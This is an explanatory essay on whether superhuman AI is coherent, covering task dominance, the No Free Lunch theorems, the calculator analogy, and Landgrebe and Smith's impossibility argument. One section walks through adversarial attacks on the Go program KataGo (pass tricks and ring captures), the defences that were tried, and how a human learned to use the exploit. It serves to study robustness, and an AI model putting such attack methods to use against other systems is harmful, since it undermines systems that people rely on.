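With equal weights, machine A's average score is also 13 points higher than machine B's, yet only A's superiority to people is open to dispute.

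Dominance also requires less measurement than a single score does. People need to be able to tell who did better at each task, which they sometimes can't, but they don't need to know how many points of translation equal a point of diagnosis, or whether 75 is "7% better" than 70. A commenter on the Princeton post objected that we know a centre fielder's component skills and can measure them objectively, and asked whether the same is true of intelligence.

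Comparing results on a list of tasks partly solves the problem of how to weight the components of intelligence, because people can inspect the results even though the components are hidden. We can count correct diagnoses without a theory of medical talent. For novels or political advice, though, judges disagree about what counts as better, so the problem of weights returns within a single task. Dividing "writing a novel" into plot, style and originality doesn't solve it, because judges must still decide how much each one matters. A machine could still clearly win such a task if most judges preferred its work, whatever they valued, but there may be tasks on which nobody can ever declare a winner.

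Under the working definition, superhuman AI also has to match or beat people at only *nearly* all tasks, so it may fall slightly short of dominance. How much this matters depends on the exceptions. Suppose the best humans score 70 on each of a hundred tasks, and a machine scores 100 on ninety-five of them and zero on the rest. With equal weights, the machine averages 95. It falls behind the humans only if the five failed tasks get more than 30% of the total weight, which someone who cared most about those tasks could reasonably give them. The objection therefore still has some force when exceptions are allowed, but it makes a few comparisons disputable instead of making every comparison arbitrary.

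### Whether anything can be better at everything

Even if intelligences can be compared, perhaps no system could come out ahead on every task, because improving one ability weakens another. Kelly writes, "You cannot optimize every dimension," and expects a mind that does everything to perform worse than specialised agents.

Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued publicly about the same issue in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, told a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is "simply an illusion". Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said that brains, like the large models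 AI companies train, are approximately Turing machines, so in theory they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess at all.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, reply that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, a person with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. They are right that this fraction is tiny. For example, a rule that takes twenty yes-or-no facts and returns a yes or a no must give an answer for each of about a million combinations of facts. For a typical rule, those answers are unrelated, so nobody can learn it. People learn the very few rules that have a pattern.

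Hassabis and LeCun can both be correct, because they mean different things by "general". Hassabis means what a mind could learn without practical limits. That standard is easy to meet, since a simple program that searches through all other programs would also meet it. LeCun means what people can do with the brains and time they have.

Neither position helps a sceptic much. If human ability is specialised, people are easier to beat. Goldfeder and colleagues make this point by asking whether Magnus Carlsen is any good at chess. He is better than almost everyone else, but a program that plays far better than he does is not particularly hard to write. They conclude that AI should aim to exceed people by specialising. LeCun's doubts about language models are separate from this argument.

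Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorems, which people often cite as proof that general intelligence is impossible. Roughly, these theorems show that all learning methods do equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. For example, suppose three switches control a lamp, which makes eight settings, and someone has tried seven of them and the lamp lit up every time. There are 256 ways the lamp could depend on the switches, and only two fit these results, one in which the lamp lights up at the eighth setting and one in which it stays dark. If all 256 are equally likely, no method of learning from the first seven settings can predict the eighth result better than a coin toss.

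Most people assume, usually correctly, that the world has patterns. Wolpert, who helped prove the No Free Lunch theorems, warns in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that the theorems are not a reason to treat all problems as equally likely. He describes that assumption as a tool for deriving other results. In a world where it held, a scientist who always chose the theory that had made the worst predictions would do as well as one who chose the best. A method's performance depends on how well it fits the problems it is actually used on.

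To answer the claim that no general-purpose algorithm exists, *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) assumes that simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) holds that a preference for simplicity is enough for learning when the data are simple. Wolpert objects that such answers only assume a particular distribution of problems. He is right about that, and right that knowing problems are not all equally likely does not tell anyone which method to use. But every learner, including every human, needs some such assumption.

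The theorems therefore rule out a method that beats all others on every possible problem, but not a machine that beats people at everything people do. Such a machine would have to do worse than people on the remaining problems combined, but almost all of those have no pattern, and nobody will ever want to solve them. The theorems apply equally to brains and computers, so they can't explain why a brain could do something that a machine cannot.

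Dominance has a similar limit. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other if the list includes every environment a computer could simulate. For any way of behaving, some environment rewards exactly that behaviour and punishes everything else. So one mind can dominate another only on a restricted list. A list of tasks that people do and care about is anthropocentric, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would point out, but it should be, because the question here is whether machines can surpass humans at human work.

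Goldfeder and colleagues also make an argument that does not depend on the theorems. They doubt that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will match a specialist at either task unless it contains specialised parts, which the working definition allows. They accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, although it can hurt when they compete.

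Superhuman AI has to beat the best people, not the best specialised machines. An AI that lost every game to the chess engine Stockfish but always beat Magnus Carlsen would still be superhuman at chess. Even if general systems must be less skilled at each task than specialised machines, they could still be better than humans at all of them.

### Where the objection succeeds

The objection refutes the idea of a natural ranking of all minds and undermines some common ways of talking about AI. "Halfway to human level" and "a thousand times smarter than us" have no definite meaning until someone specifies which tasks count and how much weight each gets. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* notes that nobody can plot the exponential growth of intelligence without a single quantity to put on the vertical axis. Good's argument about machines that design better machines could still hold,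 because skill at designing machines could grow even if "intelligence" is not a quantity. But its defenders would then need a separate reason to expect a machine that gets better at designing AI to also get better at law or medicine.

"Better than humans at nearly everything" has a meaning even if intelligence can't be compared on one scale. Kelly predicts that no one entity will do everything we do better, and this prediction could not be true or false if the phrase meant nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider superintelligence much less likely than a system with superhuman strengths and serious weaknesses, but they do not claim that the idea is incoherent. They think people will probably keep some advantages because machines work so differently from brains.

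That is a reason to expect machines to be better at some tasks than others, but they could still be better than humans at all of them. A system that scored 100, 98, 90, 80 and 71 on the five tasks would outperform people who scored 70 on each. Whether anyone can build such a system depends on how hard it is to raise the lowest score, and we can't tell how hard that is just from knowing that intelligence has many dimensions.

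## What the calculator shows about narrow and general ability

A pocket calculator is the extreme case of a machine with uneven abilities. Sceptics of superhuman AI and their opponents both cite it, and both arguments contain a mistake. Sceptics use it to show how little it means when a machine beats people at something. Their opponents say arithmetic was the first of many skills at which machines overtook us.

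### The sceptic's calculator

AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon*, a web page that sets out to correct misconceptions about AI, points out that if superintelligence simply meant exceeding human intelligence, a basic calculator would already qualify. So would a dog, at the task of catching drug smugglers. The sceptical argument that people build on this example runs as follows:

1. A calculator beats every human at arithmetic.
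2. A calculator is not a superhuman intelligence.
3. So beating every human at a task does not make a machine a superhuman intelligence.
4. So no success by an AI system is evidence of superhuman intelligence.

Step 3 is correct, because the calculator is a counterexample to the rule that any machine that beats people at something is superhuman in the general sense. People who expect superhuman AI agree. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes a passage in which Bostrom lists bats, calculators and chess programs as things that already outdo people in narrow domains. He says that further, profound issues arise only with machines general enough to substitute for people "across the board".

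Step 4 does not follow, because a set of tasks can be enough even if no single task is. Under the working definition, superhuman AI is like a medical degree, which a student earns by passing all the exams, though no single exam is enough. If step 4 were valid, no list of successes, however long, would be enough. The same reasoning would show that no person has broad ability, since each thing a person does well is only one thing.

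A sceptic could still make the weaker claim that each success provides almost no evidence of general ability. This is true of the calculator. A success is evidence of general ability only if a general system is more likely to achieve it than a narrow one, and a machine that can do nothing else can still do arithmetic perfectly, because arithmetic follows a fixed procedure.

Suppose testers give a system twenty unfamiliar jobs of different kinds, and that a general system has a 95% chance of doing any one of them well, while a narrower system has a 50% chance. One success then favours the view that the system is general by only 1.9 to 1. If the jobs are independent, twenty successes favour it by 1.9 to the twentieth power, or about 376,000 to 1. If one shared trick solves all twenty, twenty successes are hardly stronger evidence than one. So a sceptic can reasonably ask how varied the tasks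 were and how new they were to the system, but has to ask this about each system separately and cannot answer it by citing a calculator.

### The believer's calculator

The opposite argument starts from the same fact. Calculators overtook us at arithmetic, chess programs at chess and Go programs at Go. By this argument, machines will therefore overtake us at every task, and a single machine will be better than us at everything.

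The tasks that machines mastered early are a biased sample. Engineers automated arithmetic first because people had already written down exact rules for it. Chess and Go also have exact rules, and everyone agrees on the result of a game. We can't assume that machines will also master work that has neither feature.

The other problem remains even if machines do overtake us at every task. Write $B(m,t)$ for "machine $m$ is better than the best human at task $t$". The argument slides from the first of these statements to the second:

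$$\forall t\,\exists m\; B(m,t) \qquad\qquad \exists m\,\forall t\; B(m,t)$$

If for each task there is some machine that beats us, it does not follow that a single machine beats us at every task, just as everybody having a mother does not mean that one woman is the mother of everybody.

In The Technium, Kevin Kelly compares minds to physical machines. Two hundred years after the industrial revolution, machines as a class can outrun people, lift more and cut more precisely, yet no one machine can beat an average human at everything he or she does. Machines as a class can therefore outperform people for a long time without any single machine surpassing a person at everything, and Kelly expects minds to turn out the same way.

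His example shows that the gap is real, but I doubt it applies well to software. A car cannot easily double as a crane and a sewing machine, because the parts for one job add weight and get in the way of the others. Programs interfere with one another much less. A laptop can hold a calculator, a chess engine and a translator without any of them getting worse, and it has already replaced the typewriter, the adding machine and the filing cabinet. So it is easy to combine many tools for mental work in one computer, but it is less clear that the combination counts as a single machine with general ability.

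### Bundles of narrow tools

In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that narrow AI would "continue to become less narrow" as engineers combined several methods into intricate architectures. The simplest way to do this would be to collect the best program for each task and add a selector that sends each request to the right program. If each program beats the best humans at its own task, the bundle would seem to beat them at all of those tasks.

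Whether a bundle of narrow programs has general ability depends on the selector, the part that decides which program handles each request. When requests come in familiar types, a simple selector is enough. A hospital can send X-rays to one program and blood results to another by checking the file type. But suppose a baker asks whether to open a second shop. The request isn't labelled as arithmetic or law, so the selector has to work out that the answer depends on the rent, the wages and how many customers the new shop would take from the old one. It has to send the sums to the calculator and the lease to a program that reads contracts, notice if that program misreads a clause, and deal with the questions that none of its tools covers. A selector that can do this in unfamiliar situations already has much of the general ability that the bundle was supposed to supply. And if the selector is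 a person, as when people use calculators, the bundle is not an AI system.

A poor selector also makes a bundle of good tools less accurate. If each tool is right 99.9% of the time on its own task, but the selector picks the correct tool only 90% of the time and the wrong tool never gives the right answer, the bundle is right slightly less than 90% of the time. An expert who is right 95% of the time on every task is more accurate than the bundle, despite being worse than each tool at that tool's task.

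René Descartes raised a similar objection in 1637, in a passage that *Descartes's Method for Certainty of Knowledge* reproduces. He granted that machines might do many things as well as people or better, but thought they would fail at others. He wrote that reason is a universal instrument, whereas the organs of a machine "need a particular arrangement for each particular action". He concluded that no machine could have enough organs to act in all the situations of life as reason lets us act.

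This is a good argument against a bundle that needs a separate tool for every situation, because life has more situations than anyone could build tools for. But even a calculator multiplies 4,817 by 362 with the same procedure it uses for every other multiplication that fits on its display, including many that nobody has ever entered. So a mechanism does not need a new arrangement for each action, though it is still uncertain how wide a range of actions one mechanism can cover.

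The bundle reply should still worry a sceptic, because the selector does not have to be superhuman. A building contractor who is a mediocre plumber and no electrician can put up a good house by knowing whom to call and recognising bad work. Similarly, a machine with superhuman tools and the breadth and judgement of a competent person could beat the best humans at many jobs, though not all. For example, the hard part of planning ten years of scientific research is deciding what to try next, and no tool in the bundle does that for the selector. Still, anyone who accepts that machines could reach ordinary human breadth has accepted a good part of the case that superhuman AI can be built.

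### Whether the "super" lies in the equipment

Some sceptics accept that machines will outperform people very widely but deny that this would make the machines more intelligent. On their view, a machine has a faster processor, a larger memory and copies of itself that can share what they learn, but it does the same kind of thinking as a person, just as a crane does the same kind of lifting with more force. On a bolder version of this view, there are only a fixed number of basic ways to deal with a problem and people already have all of them, so a machine could use them better but could never add another.

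The bolder version needs a reason to believe that the list is complete, and being unable to imagine another item is a weak reason. Even if that version is right, an accountant could still lose every client to a machine that thinks in the ordinary way, only faster. Better equipment can also determine whether a problem gets solved at all. A lawyer who takes a month to read the documents in a case may have forgotten the first week's reading by the end, and so may miss a contradiction that is obvious to anything that can hold all of them in memory at once. The equipment view does count against the expectation that superhuman AI will have thoughts no human could ever follow, but the working definition does not require such thoughts.

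The equipment view raises a better point, which is that if a calculator is just equipment, it seems unfair to make the human compete without one. The working definition allows people ordinary tools, so the human can use a calculator too and get all the same answers a few seconds later. Unless those seconds matter, the calculator is not superhuman even at arithmetic, because it only beats people who don't have one.

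This reasoning cannot cover every tool, because if it did, a person could tie with a Go program by copying its moves. Whether a tool counts as equipment or as a competitor depends on how much of the work its user does. A calculator is equipment because its user does most of the work. When someone uses one for a tax return, they decide what counts as income and which figures to add, so if they left halfway through, the calculator would do nothing more. A Go program is a competitor because the person copying its moves does none of the work, and the program would play the same moves without them.

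The fair test for systems that fall in between is to give the system and the human the same ordinary tools. If a language model with a spreadsheet still beats a tax expert with a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet doesn't explain the model's advantage.

### From the lookup table to the language model

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* denies that there is any sharp break between narrow and general. It quotes Susan Schneider, who contrasts the "calculator-like kind of intelligence" of programs that excel at chess and Go with chatbots, which she thinks are moving towards general intelligence. Four properties help to place a system between the two:

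- range, the variety of tasks it can do
- transfer, whether it can use what it learned on some tasks to do others that nobody trained it for
- learning, whether it can pick up a new task, and how much help it needs
- choice of method, whether it decides how to tackle a task or its designers have already decided.

François Chollet similarly distinguishes skill at particular tasks from adaptability. A machine can be enormously skilled and have no adaptability.

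The clearest example is a lookup table, a stored list of questions with their answers. To multiply any two ten-digit numbers, a table would need $10^{20}$ entries, where a calculator needs one short procedure. In principle, a table could have any range, and one with a good reply to every possible message would be an excellent conversationalist. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{400}$ different strings of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Any buildable machine with a wide range must therefore work out answers it has not stored. This is why broad success is evidence of transfer only if the questions are new and did not leak into the training data.

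A chess engine can handle positions that nobody has ever seen, but only in chess. If tournament organisers changed the way the knight moves, the human players would adapt within minutes, but a programmer would have to update the engine. AI Myths calls this dependence on exact rules brittleness. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car could not make a legal chess move even with a chessboard in full view of its camera.

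AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting from little more than the rules. The engineers used the same learning method each time but trained a separate network for each game, and the one that plays Go cannot play chess. Sceptics are right that each trained network is narrow, much like a calculator, but so are enthusiasts who point out that a single method mastered all three games. The method is more general than the networks it produces, although it needs people to set it up and a task that a computer can practise millions of times with a clear result.

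AlphaFold, also from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its chemical units. It learned from shapes that laboratories had already measured, and it works on many proteins that no laboratory has examined. This transfer is useful, but it is limited to one task. People barely compete with AlphaFold by thought alone, because biologists normally find a protein's shape by experiment.

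The last case is a language model that calls a calculator. Its developers train it to write a request in a fixed format when it needs a calculation. A separate program does the calculation and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The model determines whether the question needs arithmetic, which numbers to enter and what to do with the answer. It can go wrong at each of these points, even if the calculator is perfect. But the model, which is the selector in this bundle, can also translate, write programs and summarise contracts. A user can describe an unfamiliar task, or give a few examples of it, and the model can often do it straight away. What it learns this way does not change its weights, so it is lost when the conversation ends unless someone stores notes or trains the model further.

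| System | Range | Transfer | Learning new tasks | Choice of method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | stored questions | none | only when someone adds entries | none |
| Calculator | arithmetic | to any numbers that fit | none | none |
| Chess engine | chess | to new positions | needs a programmer | chooses moves, not methods |
| AlphaFold | protein shapes | to proteins nobody has measured | needs redesign and retraining | none |
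| AlphaZero | one game per trained network | to new positions, not to other games | can learn other games, from scratch and with engineers' help | chooses moves, not methods |
| Language model with a calculator | many kinds of work with text | often, but unreliably | from a description or a few examples, usually without lasting effect | yes, including whether to calculate |

The calculator is a good comparison for the chess engine but not for the language model, because arithmetic is only a small part of what the language model can do. This difference concerns only the language model's breadth, not how well it does any one task.

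### Holes in a superhuman Go player

Large differences in ability can go unnoticed even within a single game, as researchers showed with Go between 2022 and 2024. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by completely surrounding them. The best programs had been ahead of the best humans since about 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

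Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against copies of KataGo that could not adapt. The adversary could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position but had no access to its weights. It began with random play against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

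The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer play. It won 99.9% of games, though only against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. The researchers then changed KataGo so it could not make this mistake, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against the repaired program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically gave itself a better than 99% chance of winning for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More looking ahead helped it, but not enough:

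| Positions KataGo examines per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| no looking ahead | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move. At 10 million positions, it takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

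Amateurs easily beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs. Because these results form a cycle, nobody can rank the four players by strength, even though they all play the same game.

People could use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. *Human games*, a page of records from the project, reports that Pelrine exploited the weakness in 14 of 15 games against a top KataGo program on a public server, and won 6 of 9 against another program, Leela Zero. Wang and colleagues report that Pelrine even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

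KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where this kind of attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After more training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the improved KataGo, which examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly:

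- **Practice on prepared positions.** KataGo's developer had continued to add examples of attacks to its training. A new ring attack still won 56% of games against the version from May 2024, which was examining 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary beat the version from December 2023 in 91% of games, at 512 positions per move, with an unrelated trick that got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing.
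- **An arms race.** The researchers trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last one still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move.
- **A different kind of network.** The researchers built a Go program on a transformer, the design behind most language models, in case KataGo's own design was to blame. An adversary won 78% of games against it.

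They suspect self-play is the cause, since a program that practises only against itself never meets an opponent that exploits its blind spots. Mixing network designs may help somewhat. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that one such mixture significantly reduced the success rate of a ring attack from about 70%. Tseng and colleagues describe a similar hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* is the title of one commentary on the experiments. That is a fair conclusion about the programs that lost to Pelrine if "superhuman" means reliably beating every human, but it is misleading about how they play in general. KataGo was far better than any human at normal Go, though worse than a briefly instructed novice at judging one kind of position. It came out in 2019, professionals used it for years to study the game, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody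 had exploited these weaknesses before.

A match in July 2026 shows how large the gap between KataGo and the best human players still is in normal play. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start in each game, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. In the deciding game, he also had five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. He won that game by avoiding fights and securing territory. Before the match, people in the Go world thought he would do well to win once.

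For a sceptic, the Go experiments are better evidence than the calculator. They show that a machine can perform excellently on average and still have a weakness that an opponent can find and exploit repeatedly. This matters most in work with opponents, such as negotiation, litigation and computer security. When a machine predicts the shapes of proteins, nobody steers it towards its worst cases, so a rare failure stays rare. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because such weaknesses ought to be easy to remove there, and they expect open-ended tasks to be harder.

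Their results do not show that the weaknesses are permanent. KataGo quickly learned to resist each attack it practised against, so training on a large enough variety of attacks might protect it completely. The obstacle in their arms race was that finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them.

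## The argument that minds cannot be modelled

KataGo's weaknesses are flaws in one family of programs, but ruling out superhuman AI requires an argument that applies to every program. Landgrebe and Smith offer one. They claim that nobody can model a mind mathematically, and that nobody can build an artificial mind without such a model. An obvious objection is that minds already exist, in brains made of ordinary matter.

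### What brains prove

Brains are physical and intelligent, so the laws of physics allow intelligent objects. *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), a page by the research project AI Impacts, starts from this fact and concludes that people will very probably build superhuman AI at some point.

The page adds the caveat that no single brain performs as well as the best humans at every task, so no single brain proves that such performance is possible. If a brain has room for the knowledge of only one career, a machine that could do every career would have to store far more, and might cost far more. AI Impacts replies that the whole human population can do any task as well as the most proficient human. Each task also costs only one person's labour. An operation, for example, requires paying only for the surgeon's time.

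The working definition of superhuman AI lets a single system contain many programs, so a machine equivalent of the whole population could qualify if it assigned each job to the right member. But it would only match the best humans. The existence of human brains doesn't show that anything can outperform the best of them, so the existence argument supports the possibility of human-level machines, but superhuman ones need a further argument.

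Something can also be physically possible without people being able to make it. The exact way water moved over Niagara Falls in the last ten minutes is possible, since it just happened, but nobody may ever be able to reproduce it on purpose. AI Impacts gives two reasons. The phrase "Niagara Falls ten minutes ago" identifies the movement but doesn't specify where an engineer should put any of the water, and even a good copy would soon drift away from the original. Parents make new brains through biological reproduction, but that doesn't show that anyone can make another kind of intelligence.

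AI Impacts thinks that neither difficulty applies to intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is, in effect, that both do.

### The argument in premises

Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue as follows:

1. AGI requires technology with intelligence at least comparable to a human's.
2. The only way to engineer it is to emulate the human neurocognitive system, meaning the brain and nervous system, in software.
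3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.

Therefore AGI is impossible, and so is anything more capable. The book's second edition (2025) applies the same argument to large language models.

They argue that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general cognitive ability of a crow, and they compare AGI to a perpetual-motion machine. They distinguish this from the weaker claim that current technology isn't good enough. They say the obstacle is mathematical, so faster computers won't remove it.

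By "complex" they don't mean complicated. An airliner has millions of parts, but engineers can write equations that predict how it will fly. Landgrebe and Smith call this sort of thing a logic system. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), in a review of the book, lists the seven features that they attribute to complex systems:

- the system's parts and boundaries change over time
- different kinds of parts interact in different ways
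- several of the basic physical forces act at once
- the system is non-ergodic
- a supply of energy keeps it from settling down
- its behaviour depends on a changing context
- tiny differences at the start can lead to large differences later.

Weather, economies and organisms all have these features. The AI researcher Saba (2022), in a review also titled *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, gives an example of why they might make machine learning fail. Engineers can train self-driving cars on records of traffic, but once enough of these cars are on the road, other drivers will change how they drive, and the training data will no longer match the traffic.

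### A gamble that is good on average and bad for almost everyone

The feature that Landgrebe and Smith rely on most is non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if watching one example of it for long enough gives the same average as looking at all the possible examples. A fair coin is ergodic in this sense. One person who tosses it a million times gets heads about half the time, and so do a million people who toss it once each. In symbols,

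$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{X_1 + X_2 + \cdots + X_n}{n} = E[X]$$

where

- $X_1$, $X_2$ and so on are the values of the quantity of interest at successive steps of one history
- the left-hand side is the average of those values, as the number of steps $n$ grows without limit
- $E[X]$ is the average of the quantity over all possible histories.

If the two sides differ, or if the left-hand side never settles down, the process is non-ergodic with respect to that quantity.

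To illustrate the difference, Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the game seems to offer a profit of 5% a round. But a win followed by a loss multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is a loss of 10% over two rounds, or about 5% a round.

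Two rounds are enough to show how both figures can be right. A player who starts with $100 has four equally likely results:

| First round | Second round | Final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| win | win | $225 |
| win | lose | $90 |
| lose | win | $90 |
| lose | lose | $36 |

The average is $110.25, which is a gain of 5% a round, yet three players out of four have lost money.

After 100 rounds, the average player's wealth has grown by a factor of about 131. The typical player, with fifty wins and fifty losses, has about 50 cents left of an original $100. Only about 14% of players are ahead. More than half of that average comes from the roughly one player in 60,000 who wins at least 71 rounds. The game therefore looks worth playing if judged only by the average, even though it ruins nearly everyone who keeps playing.

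So an average over many cases can be a very poor guide to what will happen in one case. But the gamble is very easy to model. The last few paragraphs describe it completely, and a short program can simulate it. The trouble with averages also disappears if we track the logarithm of the growth factor instead of wealth, because the logarithm's average over one long history is the same as its average over all players.

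Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this reply, saying that the example "does not generalise to real complex systems", which lack its recurring patterns. That is fair, since being able to model one simple process doesn't mean we can model complex ones. But the gamble does show that non-ergodicity is not what makes a process impossible to model. If brains cannot be modelled, it must be because of some other property that the gamble lacks.

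Non-ergodicity does not prevent learning either. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. This is non-ergodic because the average over the whole bag is 50% heads, but no single coin averages 50% in the long run. A learner who draws a coin and sees five heads in a row can still conclude, at odds of 59,049 to 1, that it is the kind that favours heads. The learner does this by using the flips of that coin rather than the average over the bag.

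### When the world differs from the training data

Landgrebe and Smith connect ergodicity to AI through the theory of how machines learn from examples. During training, developers measure a model's average error on the examples they have:

$$\hat{R}_n(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

where

- $f$ is the model
- $x_i$ is one of the $n$ inputs and $y_i$ is the correct answer to it
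- $\ell$ measures how bad the model's answer is
- $\hat{R}_n(f)$ is the average error.

Developers want to know a model's average error on the cases it will handle later. In statistical theory, the average error on the examples already collected is a good estimate of this, given enough examples, if both sets of cases come from the same distribution. This means the same kinds of situation occur with the same frequencies in both.

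Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition always fails for human life. People and their surroundings keep producing situations that no earlier sample contains, so the distribution a machine is used on is never the one it was trained on. A low error in training therefore does not guarantee a low error in use.

All of that could be true without any machine failing, because a model can work in a new situation even if nothing guarantees that it will. Whether it does depends on what it has learned. A model that has memorised the products of five-digit numbers will fail on six-digit numbers, but one that has learned the method of long multiplication may not. KataGo shows that the danger is real, since it played superbly until an opponent led it into positions that it had hardly ever seen in training. But its developer then trained it to handle many of them.

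Landgrebe and Smith also predict, more specifically, that machines will fail on any sequence of tokens absent from their training data. Tokens are the words and fragments of words that language models process. Taken literally, the prediction is already false, because nearly every long user message is a new sequence and models routinely answer such messages. The prediction must therefore concern situations that are new in some deeper way. That makes it harder to refute, but also harder to test until somebody specifies how much a situation must differ from the training data to count as new.

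### What networks can represent

One common reply to Landgrebe and Smith appeals to the universal approximation theorems, proved in the late 1980s. These theorems cover any rule that turns numbers into other numbers without sudden jumps, over a limited range of inputs. For any margin of error, however small, there is a neural network that matches the rule to within that margin. If intelligent behaviour is such a rule, with sensations as inputs and actions as outputs, then some network could produce it.

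Landgrebe and Smith make three objections:

- The theorems prove that a suitable network exists, but not that training would ever find it.
- They apply to a fixed rule over a limited range of inputs, whereas the range of situations in real life keeps shifting.
- They assume that there is a stable rule to approximate, which may not be true of a mind.

The first objection is correct, and it is enough to refute the claim that the theorems prove AGI is achievable. But Landgrebe and Smith accept that the capacity of networks to represent things isn't the limiting factor.

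The other two objections are weaker. A fixed rule can produce changing behaviour if its inputs include what has happened so far. A thermostat follows one rule all year and still heats the house more in January than in June. Unlike a thermostat, people learn, so they may answer the same question differently next year. But experience could change people according to a stable rule, and engineers can write programs that keep learning while in use. To rebut this, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no stable rule exists at any level, including that of brain cells strengthening and weakening their connections.

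### What computers can simulate

A deeper reply appeals to physics. The Church-Turing thesis holds that a simple idealised computer can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following fixed instructions. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a physical version, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, since he showed that an ordinary one cannot meet his standard for quantum systems.

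The argument against Landgrebe and Smith is that a universal computer could simulate a brain, because a brain is a finite physical system that changes according to physical laws. The simulation would be as intelligent as the original.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is an unproved conjecture, and that physics gives us good models of only a small, orderly part of nature. They also say that a computer can't simulate anything without the equations and the starting conditions. For a brain, that means the quantum state of about $10^{26}$ interacting particles, plus the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has these data or knows how to measure them. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system, and could not predict an open environment.

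The point about measurement is serious, and it makes a particle-by-particle copy of a living person look hopeless. Much coarser copies are difficult too. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), a reader's review of the book, notes that researchers have mapped all the connections between the roundworm *C. elegans*'s only 302 neurons, but still couldn't model its behaviour.

The last point is much less persuasive. A human mathematician is also just one history of a non-ergodic system and can't predict an open environment either. A simulated brain with eyes and hands, or even just a keyboard, could respond to events as they happened, as people do.

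This answer also depends on their concession that a brain might be simulable in principle if somebody could obtain the equations. In the same paper they say that processes nobody can model are not computable, so their position is not entirely clear. If the concession stands, the right program may well exist, and the dispute is over whether anyone can find it.

### Whether a builder needs a model

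Premises 2 and 3 of the book's argument are doubtful. Premise 2 is that engineers would have to copy the human mind, and premise 3 is that they would need a predictive model to do so.

The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that AI never aimed to copy the brain. He distinguishes emulation, which reproduces how a system works in great detail, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. Simulation is enough for general ability. There is also no generic brain to copy, because people differ. A machine just has to fall somewhere within the human range, and it can do so by a different method, as aeroplanes fly without feathers.

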